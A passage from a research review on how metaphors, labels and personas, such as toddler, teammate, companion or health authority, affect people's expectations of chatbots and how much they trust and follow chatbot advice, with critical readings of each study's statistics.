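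The researchers also conclude that people are less forgiving of a system they expect to be competent. Krishna goes further in Stanford HAI's *How to Build a Likable Chatbot* (2021), writing that people will view an agent negatively if it projects high competence, however good it is. The ratings don't support that. Even in the high-competence groups, usability ratings rose from 3.10 before the chat to 3.58 after it, which is above the middle of the scale. The chatbot exceeded these people's expectations too, though by less than in the other groups.

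### How low should expectations go?

In a follow-up with 120 people, Khadpe and colleagues used five fairly warm metaphors of increasing competence. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for the young student, 3.45 for the recent graduate and 3.35 for the trained professional, with the middle schooler between the toddler and the young student. The researchers describe a steady decline in intention to adopt as expected competence rises.

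The evidence for a steady decline is thin, because the toddler was the only metaphor that differed significantly from any other. On the desire to cooperate, the middle schooler scored lowest (3.52) and the recent graduate came second to the toddler (3.95). People who had read no metaphor thought the bot was about as competent as a recent graduate, so a bot described as a middle schooler should also have pleasantly surprised them. Perhaps only a very large surprise makes a difference, or people may have taken "toddler" as a joke, since nobody would expect a real toddler to book a flight.

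Bauer College of Business' *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction?* (2021) reports further evidence that violated expectations affect ratings more than met ones do. In an experiment with 175 people, Mark Grimes and colleagues led some to expect a human and others a chatbot, and also varied how well the system conversed. Expectancy violations theory, which *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) summarises, offers the explanation that a departure from what people expect draws their attention, so they weigh a good surprise more heavily than an equally good experience they expected.

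A company that calls its chatbot a toddler may put people off trying it. Khadpe and colleagues asked another 80 people how likely they were to try a bot, based only on its metaphor. The professional scored 3.35 and the toddler 1.63. Participants in the main experiment didn't have this choice because they were paid to use the bot. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, attracting users with a metaphor that implies competence and then lowering their expectations as soon as the chat begins, perhaps by having the "professional" introduce itself as a trainee.

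The researchers also looked for the same pattern in real products. Microsoft presented its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice as a sympathetic ear, and it gained millions of users. The company presented Tay, an English-language bot built on similar technology, as having "zero chill", and withdrew it within 16 hours because it attracted trolls. People rated Tay's description as much colder than Xiaoice's. The researchers acknowledge that such cases can't show what caused the different outcomes, and the two bots also had different users in different countries.

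### One chatbot with three supposed motives

People can judge a chatbot's competence fairly easily while booking a hotel, but its motives are harder to observe. Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, tested the effect of describing a chatbot's motives to people in advance. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 310 people talked to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, the researchers told each person that the chatbot cared about its users, had no motives, or was malicious and would try to deceive them.

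About half the participants used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early LLM, and the rest used a version of the much simpler ELIZA. The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* gives their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Introduced as caring | Introduced as having no motives | Introduced as manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 is trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
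| GPT-3 is empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| GPT-3 gives effective mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| ELIZA is trustworthy | 1.83 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

Here the final ratings follow the introduction, as assimilation predicts. Trust in the same GPT-3 chatbot was 1.3 points higher when it was introduced as "caring" than as "manipulative", which is a considerable effect. Ratings of its general helpfulness didn't differ significantly. ELIZA did badly however it was introduced, probably because its replies were so repetitive and nonsensical.

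People also accepted some introductions more readily than others. According to MIT News, 88% of those told that the chatbot was caring came to believe it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives. Fewer than half of those told that it was manipulative came to believe it. Ruby Liu, one of the lead researchers, suggests that a warning prompts people to form their own opinion.

An unfavourable description may not be enough to lower people's expectations of an AI, even when they have no evidence against it. In *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) told 64 people that an AI would adjust the pace of a letter-recognition task to suit them, though there was no AI. Some read that it had improved earlier users' performance, others that it had worsened performance and raised stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI, and an online repetition with 95 people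 confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. The supposed system was not a chatbot.

### The feedback loop between user and chatbot

A metaphor can also change what a chatbot writes, because an LLM's replies depend partly on the user's tone. Someone who believes the chatbot cares may write more warmly. The chatbot then tends to reply warmly, which seems to confirm the belief and encourages another friendly message. Suspicion can build up in the same way. So two people who start with identical chatbots can soon be reading different replies, and each may have good reason for their opinion of the replies they got.

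Pataranutaporn and colleagues looked for this loop by scoring how positive or negative each message was, using two automatic methods. Among GPT-3 users who judged the chatbot manipulative, both the users' messages and the chatbot's became more negative as the conversation went on. The evidence for a positive loop is much weaker. Among users who judged it caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, but the trend was significant by only one method (p = .04, against p = .06 for the other), and the users' own messages showed no trend. Conversations with ELIZA, which follows fixed rules, showed no sign of a loop in either direction.

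Even the downward spiral may not have started with the introduction. The researchers grouped people by what they believed after the conversation, so a chat that went badly for some other reason could have led a user to call the chatbot manipulative. The published averages imply that this group had only about 16 people, and the statistical test treated each of their messages as a separate observation. The spiral is plausible, given how LLMs work, but this experiment doesn't establish how strong it is.

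### Later tests with language models

The most direct recent test used product names and scores instead of metaphors. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six now outdated models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 or from Claude 3 to Claude 4. An introductory page named the model and rated its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants saw the correct page, a third saw the page for a stronger model, and the rest saw the page for a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

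Before the tasks, people with oversold models rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and people with undersold models rated theirs at 4.79. During the tasks, the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, but the oversold models were still rated higher at the end. By the formula above, this is assimilation, because the final ratings were in the same order as the expectations. In the travel experiment, the final ratings were in the opposite order.

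Morabito and colleagues report no significance test for the gap that remained, but one feature of the design strengthens their case. Two thirds of the people with oversold models were using the weakest model in its family, and two thirds of those with undersold models were using the strongest. If people had judged by experience alone, the undersold models should have finished ahead.

Low expectations helped a bot introduced as a toddler but not one introduced as GPT-3.5. The product pages used to introduce GPT-3.5 may have differed too little for users to notice. On five-point scales of usefulness or ease of use, the product pages moved expectations by 0.25 points and the travel metaphors by 0.69. The tasks also differed. Users can easily see that a bot has found a suitable hotel, but whether an acronym is funny is a matter of taste, which leaves more room for expectations to affect their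 judgment. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations against each other.

The description did not significantly affect the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model, but it may have affected how people worked. On the acronyms, people with oversold models sent more and shorter messages, and what they submitted was closer to the model's own wording (0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for undersold models). That looks like heavier reliance on the model, but the uneven mix of models weakens the comparison, since people may prompt a weak model differently from a strong one.

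Participants revised their opinion of a model according to whether it had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it. The quality of their work didn't predict how their opinion changed. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users are "still rating the pitch, not the product", but a link between quality and opinion would have been hard to detect, because GPT-5 marked the work and its marks correlated only weakly with those of human judges (0.30).

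Studies of people's own expectations have mixed results. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of search with an LLM, people who more often found that replies exceeded their expectations were only slightly more satisfied with the session (a correlation of 0.17). *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) examines an LLM that guided group discussions. In one experiment, participants who were lukewarm about the LLM beforehand made up 26% of the sample but gave 49% of the low satisfaction ratings. This fits assimilation, although some people may simply rate everything harshly. About half of the lukewarm participants were won over.

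An introduction may affect people even if it comes after they have used a system. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of health messages, people changed which messages they preferred after learning how a computer had produced them, regardless of what they had thought of the messages while using them. The crime experiments had suggested that a metaphor at the end of a text has no effect, so a late label may influence people in another way, perhaps by making them reconsider earlier judgments.

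### Why a pleasant surprise is not calibrated trust

Everyone in the travel experiment used the same service, with the same workers and database, so calibrated trust should have been the same whichever metaphor people had read. But their willingness to keep using the bot differed by 0.83 points. That difference came from the introduction, so at least one group's willingness must have been a poor guide to the bot's quality.

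Khadpe and colleagues didn't measure trust, but suggest studying it in later work, along with tasks that fail. The experiment included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the toddler metaphor made participants better at rejecting wrong answers. Morabito and colleagues' result on quality doesn't answer this question either. They point out that when people create something with an LLM, the model produces much of the work regardless of what its users think of it. But when people have to accept or reject advice, misplaced trust leads directly to mistakes.

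Low expectations could lead users to check a chatbot's answers either less or more. For example, a travel chatbot might be nearly always right about flight times but often wrong about refunds. A user who expects it to perform like a toddler asks about flights first and gets three good answers. Because the chatbot has done so much better than expected, the user may then accept a wrong answer about refunds. A more cautious user might still expect little and check everything, including the flight times. Neither user has learned that the chatbot is less reliable about refunds than about flight times.

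In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025), showing users more of how a conversational search system worked made the gap between their expectations and their experience vary less, but it also lowered their satisfaction. A company that chose how to introduce its system by user ratings alone would have a reason to leave such information out, even though it can help people understand the system.

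## Presenting chatbots as machines, tools or companions

An introduction to a chatbot can describe what kind of thing it is as well as how good it is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed Americans short videos that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. In their first experiment, they measured what people believed about LLMs and how much they said they trusted them. In the second, they also gave people a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and recorded whether people followed those answers.

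### Three stances and three videos

The videos draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain and predict what a complex system does. A person can take the physical stance and look at the causes inside the system, take the design stance and expect the system to do what it is for, or take the intentional stance and treat it as an agent with beliefs and goals. For example, an engineer could trace the current through a chess computer's circuits, and a buyer could read in the manual what each button does. But an opponent does best to assume that the computer wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. The opponent can assume this without believing that the computer has feelings about losing.

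| Video | Stance | Main content | Picture of the LLM | What the narrator finally calls LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Physical | How an LLM predicts the next word | A box | "computer programs" |
| Tool | Design | What LLMs are useful for, with tips | A box | "tools" |
| Companion | Intentional | Friendship, empathy and personality | A robot | "social and intelligent beings" |

Each video lasted less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator and similar passages about how LLMs learn from text. In the machine video, the narrator explained next-word prediction with the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...", which an LLM might continue with "beach" or "mountains". The tool video advised people to ask for the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of just asking about Paris. The companion video compared talking to an LLM to talking to a close friend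 "who truly cares about you".

The videos match Dennett's stances only loosely. The machine video explained a procedure that engineers designed, so it arguably belongs under the design stance rather than the physical stance, which is about physics. The companion video went further than the intentional stance requires, because its narrator told viewers that LLMs really do develop empathy and compassion. A chess player who takes the intentional stance credits a computer with a plan as a handy way to predict its moves.

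The videos differed in more than their metaphors. Only the tool video included practical advice, and only the companion video showed a robot. None of the scripts explicitly mentioned that LLMs sometimes state falsehoods, so any effect on how people handled wrong answers would have to come from viewers' own inferences.

### More mind, but no more trust

For the first experiment, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 people in November 2024 who knew little about AI, though 94% had at least a bachelor's degree. About a quarter watched each video and the rest watched none. Everyone then rated LLMs from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable) on 40 capacities, such as remembering, having intentions or feeling tired. A statistical analysis sorted these capacities into three groups, which the researchers called cognitive, emotional and physiological.

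The companion video raised average ratings of LLMs' cognitive capacities (5.00 among its viewers, compared with 4.47 among everyone else) and emotional capacities (2.15 compared with 1.62), though its viewers still rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale. They also rated LLMs as more human-like (2.62 compared with 2.15). Ratings of physiological capacities hardly differed.

The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five of the 40 capacities that the narrator had mentioned. Viewers therefore seem to have drawn conclusions that the video hadn't stated, rather than only repeating what they heard. Conceptual metaphor theory predicts that comparisons work this way. But the researchers had asked viewers to answer from experience and from "what you just learned in the video", so some may have reported what the video implied without believing it.

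The machine and tool videos had no detectable effect on beliefs about LLMs' minds, perhaps because they contained little that was new to people. "Tool" was already one of the most common metaphors in the American survey. By contrast, 79% of the participants had never heard of Replika, an AI companion app, so the idea of an LLM as a friend was probably less familiar.

Subtler wording may have less effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), an experiment with 529 people, human-like wording in a news story did not affect the mental capacities participants attributed to LLMs.

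Trust was lowest after the companion video. It should have been highest there if people trusted a chatbot more because they thought it had more of a mind. Participants rated the statement "I trust the results from LLMs" from 1 to 7, averaging 4.77 after the tool video and 4.31 after the companion video, with the other two groups in between. We therefore can't tell whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both.

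The scripts themselves may explain this result, for reasons that have little to do with minds. The tool video ended by telling people to learn how to use LLMs "to obtain reliable information", while the companion video ended by raising the question of "when we can trust them". The tool video's tips may also have helped. Its viewers were more confident that they could get LLMs to do what they wanted (5.39) than people who saw no video (4.70), but so were viewers of the machine video (5.15), which gave no tips.

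Chen and colleagues also found that people felt more positive about LLMs after the machine video than after no video (4.98 compared with 4.48). Explaining plainly that LLMs predict words evidently doesn't have to put people off, even though critics often use the same facts to argue that claims about AI are exaggerated.

### What people did with Theta's answers

The second experiment took place nine months later, in August 2025, with 604 people who used LLMs no more than about twice a week. They watched one of the same videos or no video, and answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious system called Theta. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had written Theta's replies in advance. The task came from earlier work by Kim and colleagues.

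Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. Within each set, two replies were consistent and two contradicted themselves. In one reply, for example, Theta correctly said that people can scuba dive at Port Royal, a sunken city off Jamaica. It then said that the government had completely banned diving there, but that licensed companies take divers to see it. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for contradictions that a careful reader would catch but a skimmer might miss.

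The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs. Half the participants gave their ratings before working with Theta and half afterwards. Among those who had seen the companion video, the average cognitive rating was 5.83 before and 5.41 afterwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that using the answers weakened the video's effect, which holds in comparison with people who saw no video. But the tool group's ratings were also lower afterwards, and by more (5.33 before, 4.79 after), so the gap between the companion and tool groups did not shrink.

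The videos made almost no difference to how often people's final answers matched Theta's. The rate was 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% after no video. Each figure is uncertain by about five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference but probably not a large one.

Participants' beliefs about LLMs also give reason to expect only a small difference. People who attributed more cognitive capacities to LLMs agreed with Theta more often, but emotional capacities had no clear link with agreement. In the researchers' model, each extra point on the cognitive scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement, which would take agreement from 75% to about 78%. So even if the belief caused the agreement, a video that raised the belief by half a point would raise agreement by only about 1.5 percentage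 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect reliably.

### Why rejecting contradictions did not help

The videos affected reliance in only one way. All groups agreed less often with replies that contradicted themselves, but the drop was largest among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 87% of consistent replies and 57% of contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups (about 64% for contradictory replies if the machine group is excluded). Chen and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and the result was statistically significant (p = .004). They suggest that thinking of LLMs as machines may help people stay vigilant.

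Noticing a contradiction is a good habit, but it could not help anyone choose the right answer here, because Theta was right in half of its contradictory replies. Suppose people respond to 100 such replies and are equally likely to agree with the right and wrong ones. If they agree with 64%, they get 32 questions right by agreeing and 18 by disagreeing, for a total of 50. If they agree with 57%, the total is still 50.

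Participants' overall results follow the same pattern:

| Theta's reply | People who agreed with it | People who chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 71% | 67% |
| Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| Consistent | 85% | 45% |
| Contradictory | 62% | 45% |

(The first two rows don't match exactly because Chen and colleagues estimated agreement and accuracy with separate statistical models.)

People were much more reluctant to accept contradictory replies, but they chose the right answer equally often whether or not the replies were contradictory. They agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .056). Those two rates of agreement give a discrimination score (d') of about −0.29. Participants got fewer questions right than they would have by agreeing with every reply, which would have given them the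 right answer half the time.

The choice of questions probably explains this. One asked whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. The two species have similar numbers of hairs, and gorillas' are just thicker and longer, but most people would guess that the answer is yes. When Theta was wrong, its answer often agreed with what people already thought, so the negative d' doesn't show that people generally prefer false answers from chatbots.

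The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions, but the published results can't show whether it helped them tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones. In their main model, Chen and colleagues assumed that the effect of Theta's correctness was the same for every video. Their appendix reports accuracy by whether Theta was right and by whether it contradicted itself, but not by video.

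Even that greater sensitivity may not have come from the metaphor. In the first experiment, only the machine group had to answer four comprehension questions, on topics such as how LLMs choose the next word. If the second experiment included the same quiz, it could have prompted people in that group to read more closely. A fair test would quiz every group on its own video.

Outside the experiment, contradictory answers are probably wrong more often than consistent ones, so the machine group's greater suspicion of them could be useful. But on a question with two possible answers, rejecting a contradictory reply improves accuracy only if such replies are wrong more than half the time. If 70 in 100 are right, people who agree with 64% of both the right and the wrong replies make about 56 correct choices, and people who agree with 57% make about 53. If only 30 in 100 are right, the more suspicious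 group does better, with about 47 correct choices compared with 44.

People who look up the facts avoid this problem because they don't have to guess from the contradiction alone. Contradictions did seem to make people want more information. They wrote a follow-up question for Theta after 43% of contradictory replies and 22% of consistent ones, and spent about 77 seconds on contradictory replies and 57 on consistent ones. But they received no answers, so the experiment could not show whether checking would have corrected their mistakes.

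### Which beliefs about minds go with taking advice

The link between cognitive capacities and agreement in the Theta experiment fits an earlier study. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans about ChatGPT's mind and tested how often they took its advice. Psychologists often divide beliefs about minds into beliefs about intelligence, which includes reasoning, planning and memory, and beliefs about experience, which includes pleasure, fear and other feelings. People can believe that something has a lot of one and little of the other.

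Participants rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence and ten related to experience. The average was 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When asked to rate whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, about 43% gave the lowest possible answer, and the average was 22.

In each of the advice task's 40 rounds, participants said which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what "ChatGPT" had chosen, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the same test earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. Because participants answered before seeing the advice, a changed answer is better evidence of the advice's influence than agreement with Theta was.

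The advice disagreed with people's first answers 39% of the time, and people switched in 58% of those cases. Those who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among people who attributed almost no feelings to it, the researchers' model implies that an intelligence rating ten points higher went with a switching rate about three percentage points higher. Higher ratings for experience went with slightly less switching. The data were about 50 times as likely if consciousness ratings had no correlation with taking advice as if they had a positive one.

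Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs that a system is accurate, but may see an emotional system as volatile or biased. If so, calling a chatbot a companion could encourage people to follow its answers by making it seem more intelligent, but also discourage them by making it seem more emotional. These opposing effects could help explain why the companion video left agreement with Theta almost unchanged, though neither study tested the idea.

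People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said that they trusted it more in general (r = 0.25), even though they took its advice no more often. Someone who measured only stated trust could therefore conclude that believing in a chatbot's consciousness leads people to depend on it. Stated trust was still related to behaviour. Trust in ChatGPT on the population task correlated quite strongly with switching (r = 0.58), and general trust less strongly (r = 0.41). Asking about trust on the task at hand seems to predict behaviour better than asking about trust in AI advice in general.

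Chen and colleagues assigned their videos at random, whereas Colombatto and colleagues compared people who already held different beliefs, as did the American metaphor survey. This difference may explain why the correlation with general trust appears to conflict with the low trust that Chen and colleagues found after the companion video. AI enthusiasts may be more inclined both to think that ChatGPT is conscious and to say that they trust it.

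Colombatto and colleagues write that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent "enhanced trust", but they did not vary how intelligent participants thought it was, so they cannot show that this perception caused the trust.

Taking more advice also did not clearly improve accuracy. People got 62.7% of the questions right at first and 63.1% after seeing the advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice itself was right 62.5% of the time. We estimate from these averages that, when the advice contradicted their first answer, people accepted about 60% of the right advice and 57% of the wrong advice, so they barely distinguished between the two (d' of about 0.07).

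Participants had little chance to learn to recognise good advice, because nobody told them whether the advice had been right. They switched about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, and those who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to take it. Belief in ChatGPT's intelligence was therefore linked to how readily people accepted advice in general, and there is no evidence that it helped them tell good advice from bad.

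### Tools, teammates and AI employees

Employers, too, increasingly have to choose whether to call an AI system a tool, a teammate or even an employee. *What's in a Name?*, published in *Human Factors* in June 2026, reports three studies of these labels. The first surveyed 751 Americans who used AI at work at least once a week. The other two gave people hypothetical scenarios and varied the label.

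People attributed more of a mind to an AI teammate, and attributing more of a mind went with greater acceptance of the AI. But once the researchers held beliefs about its mind constant, the label "teammate" was linked to lower acceptance on some measures. The total effect of a label is the sum of these two parts:

total effect = effect through beliefs about the AI's mind + remaining effect

If the first part is positive and the second negative, the label may change acceptance very little overall. The second part is harder to interpret because the researchers assigned the labels at random but not the beliefs. People with the same beliefs under different labels may therefore have differed in other ways.

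Training people to think of AI as a partner also had mixed results in a field experiment, *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). The training improved people's overall beliefs about working with AI, especially about exploring with it. But it did not significantly change the belief it addressed most directly, that AI is a "thought partner", after correction for the number of tests (p = .15).

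In *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers told interviewers that they worried about who would be responsible for an AI teammate's mistakes. "It's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore," said one researcher. For this reason, some delayed using capable systems or avoided them. They were happier to treat an LLM as a collaborator when brainstorming, because they would judge the ideas themselves before using any. For these people, the teammate metaphor could lead them to rely too little on LLMs for serious work.

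Unclear responsibility could also make people careless. Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people make less effort in a group than alone. Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes two experiments, each with 400 people, on whether calling an AI a teammate instead of a tool has this effect. Participants screened investments in one experiment and moderated online content in the other. According to the study's full title, the teammate label induces loafing. The second experiment also varied how accountable people were for their work, to see whether accountability could prevent loafing.

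*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, measured carelessness more directly by counting the errors that managers caught. Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow.

Wiles and colleagues then gave all the managers the same five documents, which contained planted errors. Some managers read that the documents came from an AI tool, some from an AI employee and some from a human employee. According to Success magazine, the AI employee was called "Alex-3" and the human "Alex". The managers had 20 minutes, and the researchers judged 813 of the responses reliable.

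Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did seem to matter among those whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. In that group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who thought an AI tool had. Wiles and colleagues describe this as a 16% fall, which implies that these managers caught about 37% of errors, compared with 44% for the AI tool group. They also assigned less responsibility to themselves and more to the AI.

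This is the clearest sign so far that a label can affect how well people check an AI's work, but it comes from a small part of the sample. If 23% of the 813 reliable responses came from organisations with AI on the chart, each version of the experiment had only about 60 such managers. A difference found in one subgroup but not overall may be due to chance.

Organisations that listed AI agents on their charts tended to be larger, were more often in technology or finance, and had managers who were keener on AI. If the difference is real, any of these characteristics, rather than the chart itself, could explain why the label mattered there and not elsewhere.

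Catching fewer errors at the first review also doesn't necessarily make the final documents worse. Managers in the same subgroup asked for additional review 22 percentage points more often when the author was an AI employee. A second reader might have found the errors the first one missed, unless that reader also assumed that someone else was responsible.

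## Chatbots given the role of doctor, assistant or friend

A company can design a chatbot to act like a doctor, an assistant or a friend in every reply. Designers call this character a persona. They create it with a name, picture, voice and manner of speaking, and with smaller choices such as whether the chatbot uses "I", cites sources or remembers earlier conversations.

A voice or a friendly tone may affect trust by making the chatbot seem more human, and a job title may do so by making it seem more expert. A role can also suggest who is responsible for an answer, such as a colleague or a government department. A persona often changes the chatbot's answers as well, so its effects are harder to isolate than those of a description that people read beforehand.

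### Voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 Americans asked a simulated LLM 20 set questions about health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone read the same answers, but about half also heard them in a computer-generated voice. The answers began with "Here's what I found" for some people and "Here's what the system found" for others.

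People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like and its answers as more accurate. The voice raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating only slightly, by about a fifth at most. The margin of error printed for this result is suspiciously narrow, about a seventh of the margin for the same comparison of risk ratings, but the result would probably hold with a wider one. The voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall or whether they said they would check its answers elsewhere.

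Using the word "I" didn't make the system seem more human, and it affected accuracy ratings only on some topics. Answers about medicines seemed slightly more accurate with "I", while answers about careers seemed slightly less accurate. The researchers speculate that "I" suggests an expert in the first case and a personal opinion in the second. They add that people may have ignored a phrase that opened every answer.

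People who saw the system as more human-like rated it as more trustworthy. But one of the five questions about human-likeness asked how competent the system was, so the two ratings partly measured the same thing.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 1,530 Americans. Giving the system a voice raised ratings of its human-likeness and accuracy, while having it say "I" had no general effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 trusted the system less than older people did, but the study found no sign that the voice affected the generations differently.

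### Warmth, competence and empathy

A persona's manner seems to matter more than its pronouns. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For half the participants, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other half, the instructions set its cognitive empathy (understanding someone's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Participants rated each combination from 1 to 7.

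| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | Not significant | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | Not significant |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, although the two predicted trust about equally well in the American metaphor survey. People saw a chatbot that seemed to share their feelings as more human but no more trustworthy. Similarly, Colombatto and colleagues found that people took more advice from ChatGPT if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it had feelings.

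Most of the gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so a chatbot that is already fairly friendly may gain little trust by becoming friendlier. People found the chatbot more human when they discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed biology or history, but the topic did not affect how much they trusted it.

Competence may have had a large effect on trust because of the quality of the answers, not just the image the chatbot projected. A chatbot told to show minimal competence probably gave worse answers, in which case trusting it less was sensible. Each person also tried all nine combinations of levels, which may have made the differences more noticeable than they would be to someone who uses one chatbot. Because the study measured only stated trust, it can't show whether warmth makes people accept more wrong answers.

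### Doctor or encyclopedia, adviser or calculator

*Examining Humanness as a Metaphor to Design Voice User Interfaces* (Desai, Dubiel and Leiva, 2024) compared four roles for a voice assistant called Z. In scripted conversations with a user, Z acted as a doctor or a health encyclopedia to talk about exercise, and as a financial adviser or a calculator to talk about life insurance. The 240 participants, all Americans who used voice assistants every week, listened to recordings of all four roles. Half were told before each recording what Z was "modeled after".

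| Measure | Doctor | Health encyclopedia | Financial adviser | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1–7) | 5.43 | 5.32 | 5.27 | 5.26 |
| Liking (1–5) | 4.32 | 4.22 | 4.25 | 4.21 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.66 | 5.63 | 5.59 | 5.57 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.43 | 4.40 |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 4.92 | 4.86 | 4.91 | 4.86 |

In the health conversations, people rated the doctor about a tenth of a point higher than the encyclopedia on both enjoyment and liking. No other difference within either subject was statistically significant.

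When Desai and colleagues combined the two subjects, people trusted the human roles significantly more (p = .019), but only by 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. The combined figures contain at least one mistake, since the average intention to adopt is 4.86 each for the encyclopedia and the calculator but 4.88 for the two together.

Desai and colleagues also report that people were keener to adopt the encyclopedia and calculator chatbots when they hadn't been told about the metaphor. They advise designers to use non-human personas without announcing them. The evidence for this is weak, since the result only just reached significance (p = .044) and came from one of many tests.

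The roles differed in their use of sources as well as in character. The encyclopedia attributed its advice on exercise to the American Heart Association, while the doctor gave the same advice without a source. Some listeners found the doctor easier to follow for that reason, and others were more inclined to listen to the encyclopedia because it cited sources. The two effects may have cancelled out in the trust ratings.

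The wording also changed how people heard Z's voice, although it was the same synthetic voice throughout. One person found the calculator's voice "more clinical and less friendly", and another heard "genuine care" in the financial adviser's.

The experiment can't show how a role affects reliance, because participants only listened and had no advice to accept or reject. Desai and colleagues cite another experiment, by Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2021), which found that investors were more likely to follow an automated financial adviser when it had fewer human characteristics, while the reverse was true of human advisers.

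A role may also lose its influence over time. According to other research Desai and colleagues cite, people at first expect human-like efficiency from a voice assistant because companies advertise it as an assistant. After long use, they expect less and come to treat it as a thing.

### Four roles for a health chatbot

The strongest evidence that a role can change reliance comes from rural India, where nearly a million community health workers, known as ASHAs, support mothers and newborn babies. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 of them mock-ups of WhatsApp chatbots in four roles. For example, each role gave its own version of the advice that babies should have the BCG vaccine at birth:

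- A neutral chatbot, with a picture of a robot, simply stated the advice.
- A chatbot that reported what colleagues do added that 84% of local ASHAs follow it.
- A friend attributed the advice to Radhika, an ASHA in the area.
- An authority, with the health department's emblem, attributed it to official guidelines.

Each worker judged four pieces of advice and said whether they would follow each one. About half the advice was wrong. Two pieces were on routine questions with clear answers, and two were on harder cases, such as a pregnant woman who wants to give birth in a health facility but whose family objects.

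Wadhwa and colleagues calculated four measures. "Overall trust" is the share of all advice that workers would follow, "appropriate trust" is the share of right advice they would follow (H), and "overreliance" is the share of wrong advice they would follow (F). They call H − F "calibrated trust", but it is a simple measure of how well workers tell right advice from wrong. It is 100 percentage points for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong, and 0 for someone who follows both equally often.

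In the clear cases, the workers would have followed 85% of the right advice and 59% of the wrong advice. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between roles.

| Role | Right advice followed, clear cases | Wrong advice followed, clear cases | Right advice followed, ambiguous cases | Wrong advice followed, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 56% | 86% | 53% |
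| What colleagues do | 87% | 57% | 71% | 80% |
| Friend | 75% | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Authority | 90% | 9% | 89% | 7% |

With the authority, workers rejected nearly all the wrong advice and still accepted about 90% of the right advice, so they were distinguishing between the two, not just becoming more suspicious. Their discrimination score (d') was about 2.6 in the clear cases and 2.7 in the ambiguous ones, compared with 0.8 and 1.0 for the neutral chatbot. With the friend, workers accepted wrong advice at least as readily as right advice in both kinds of case.

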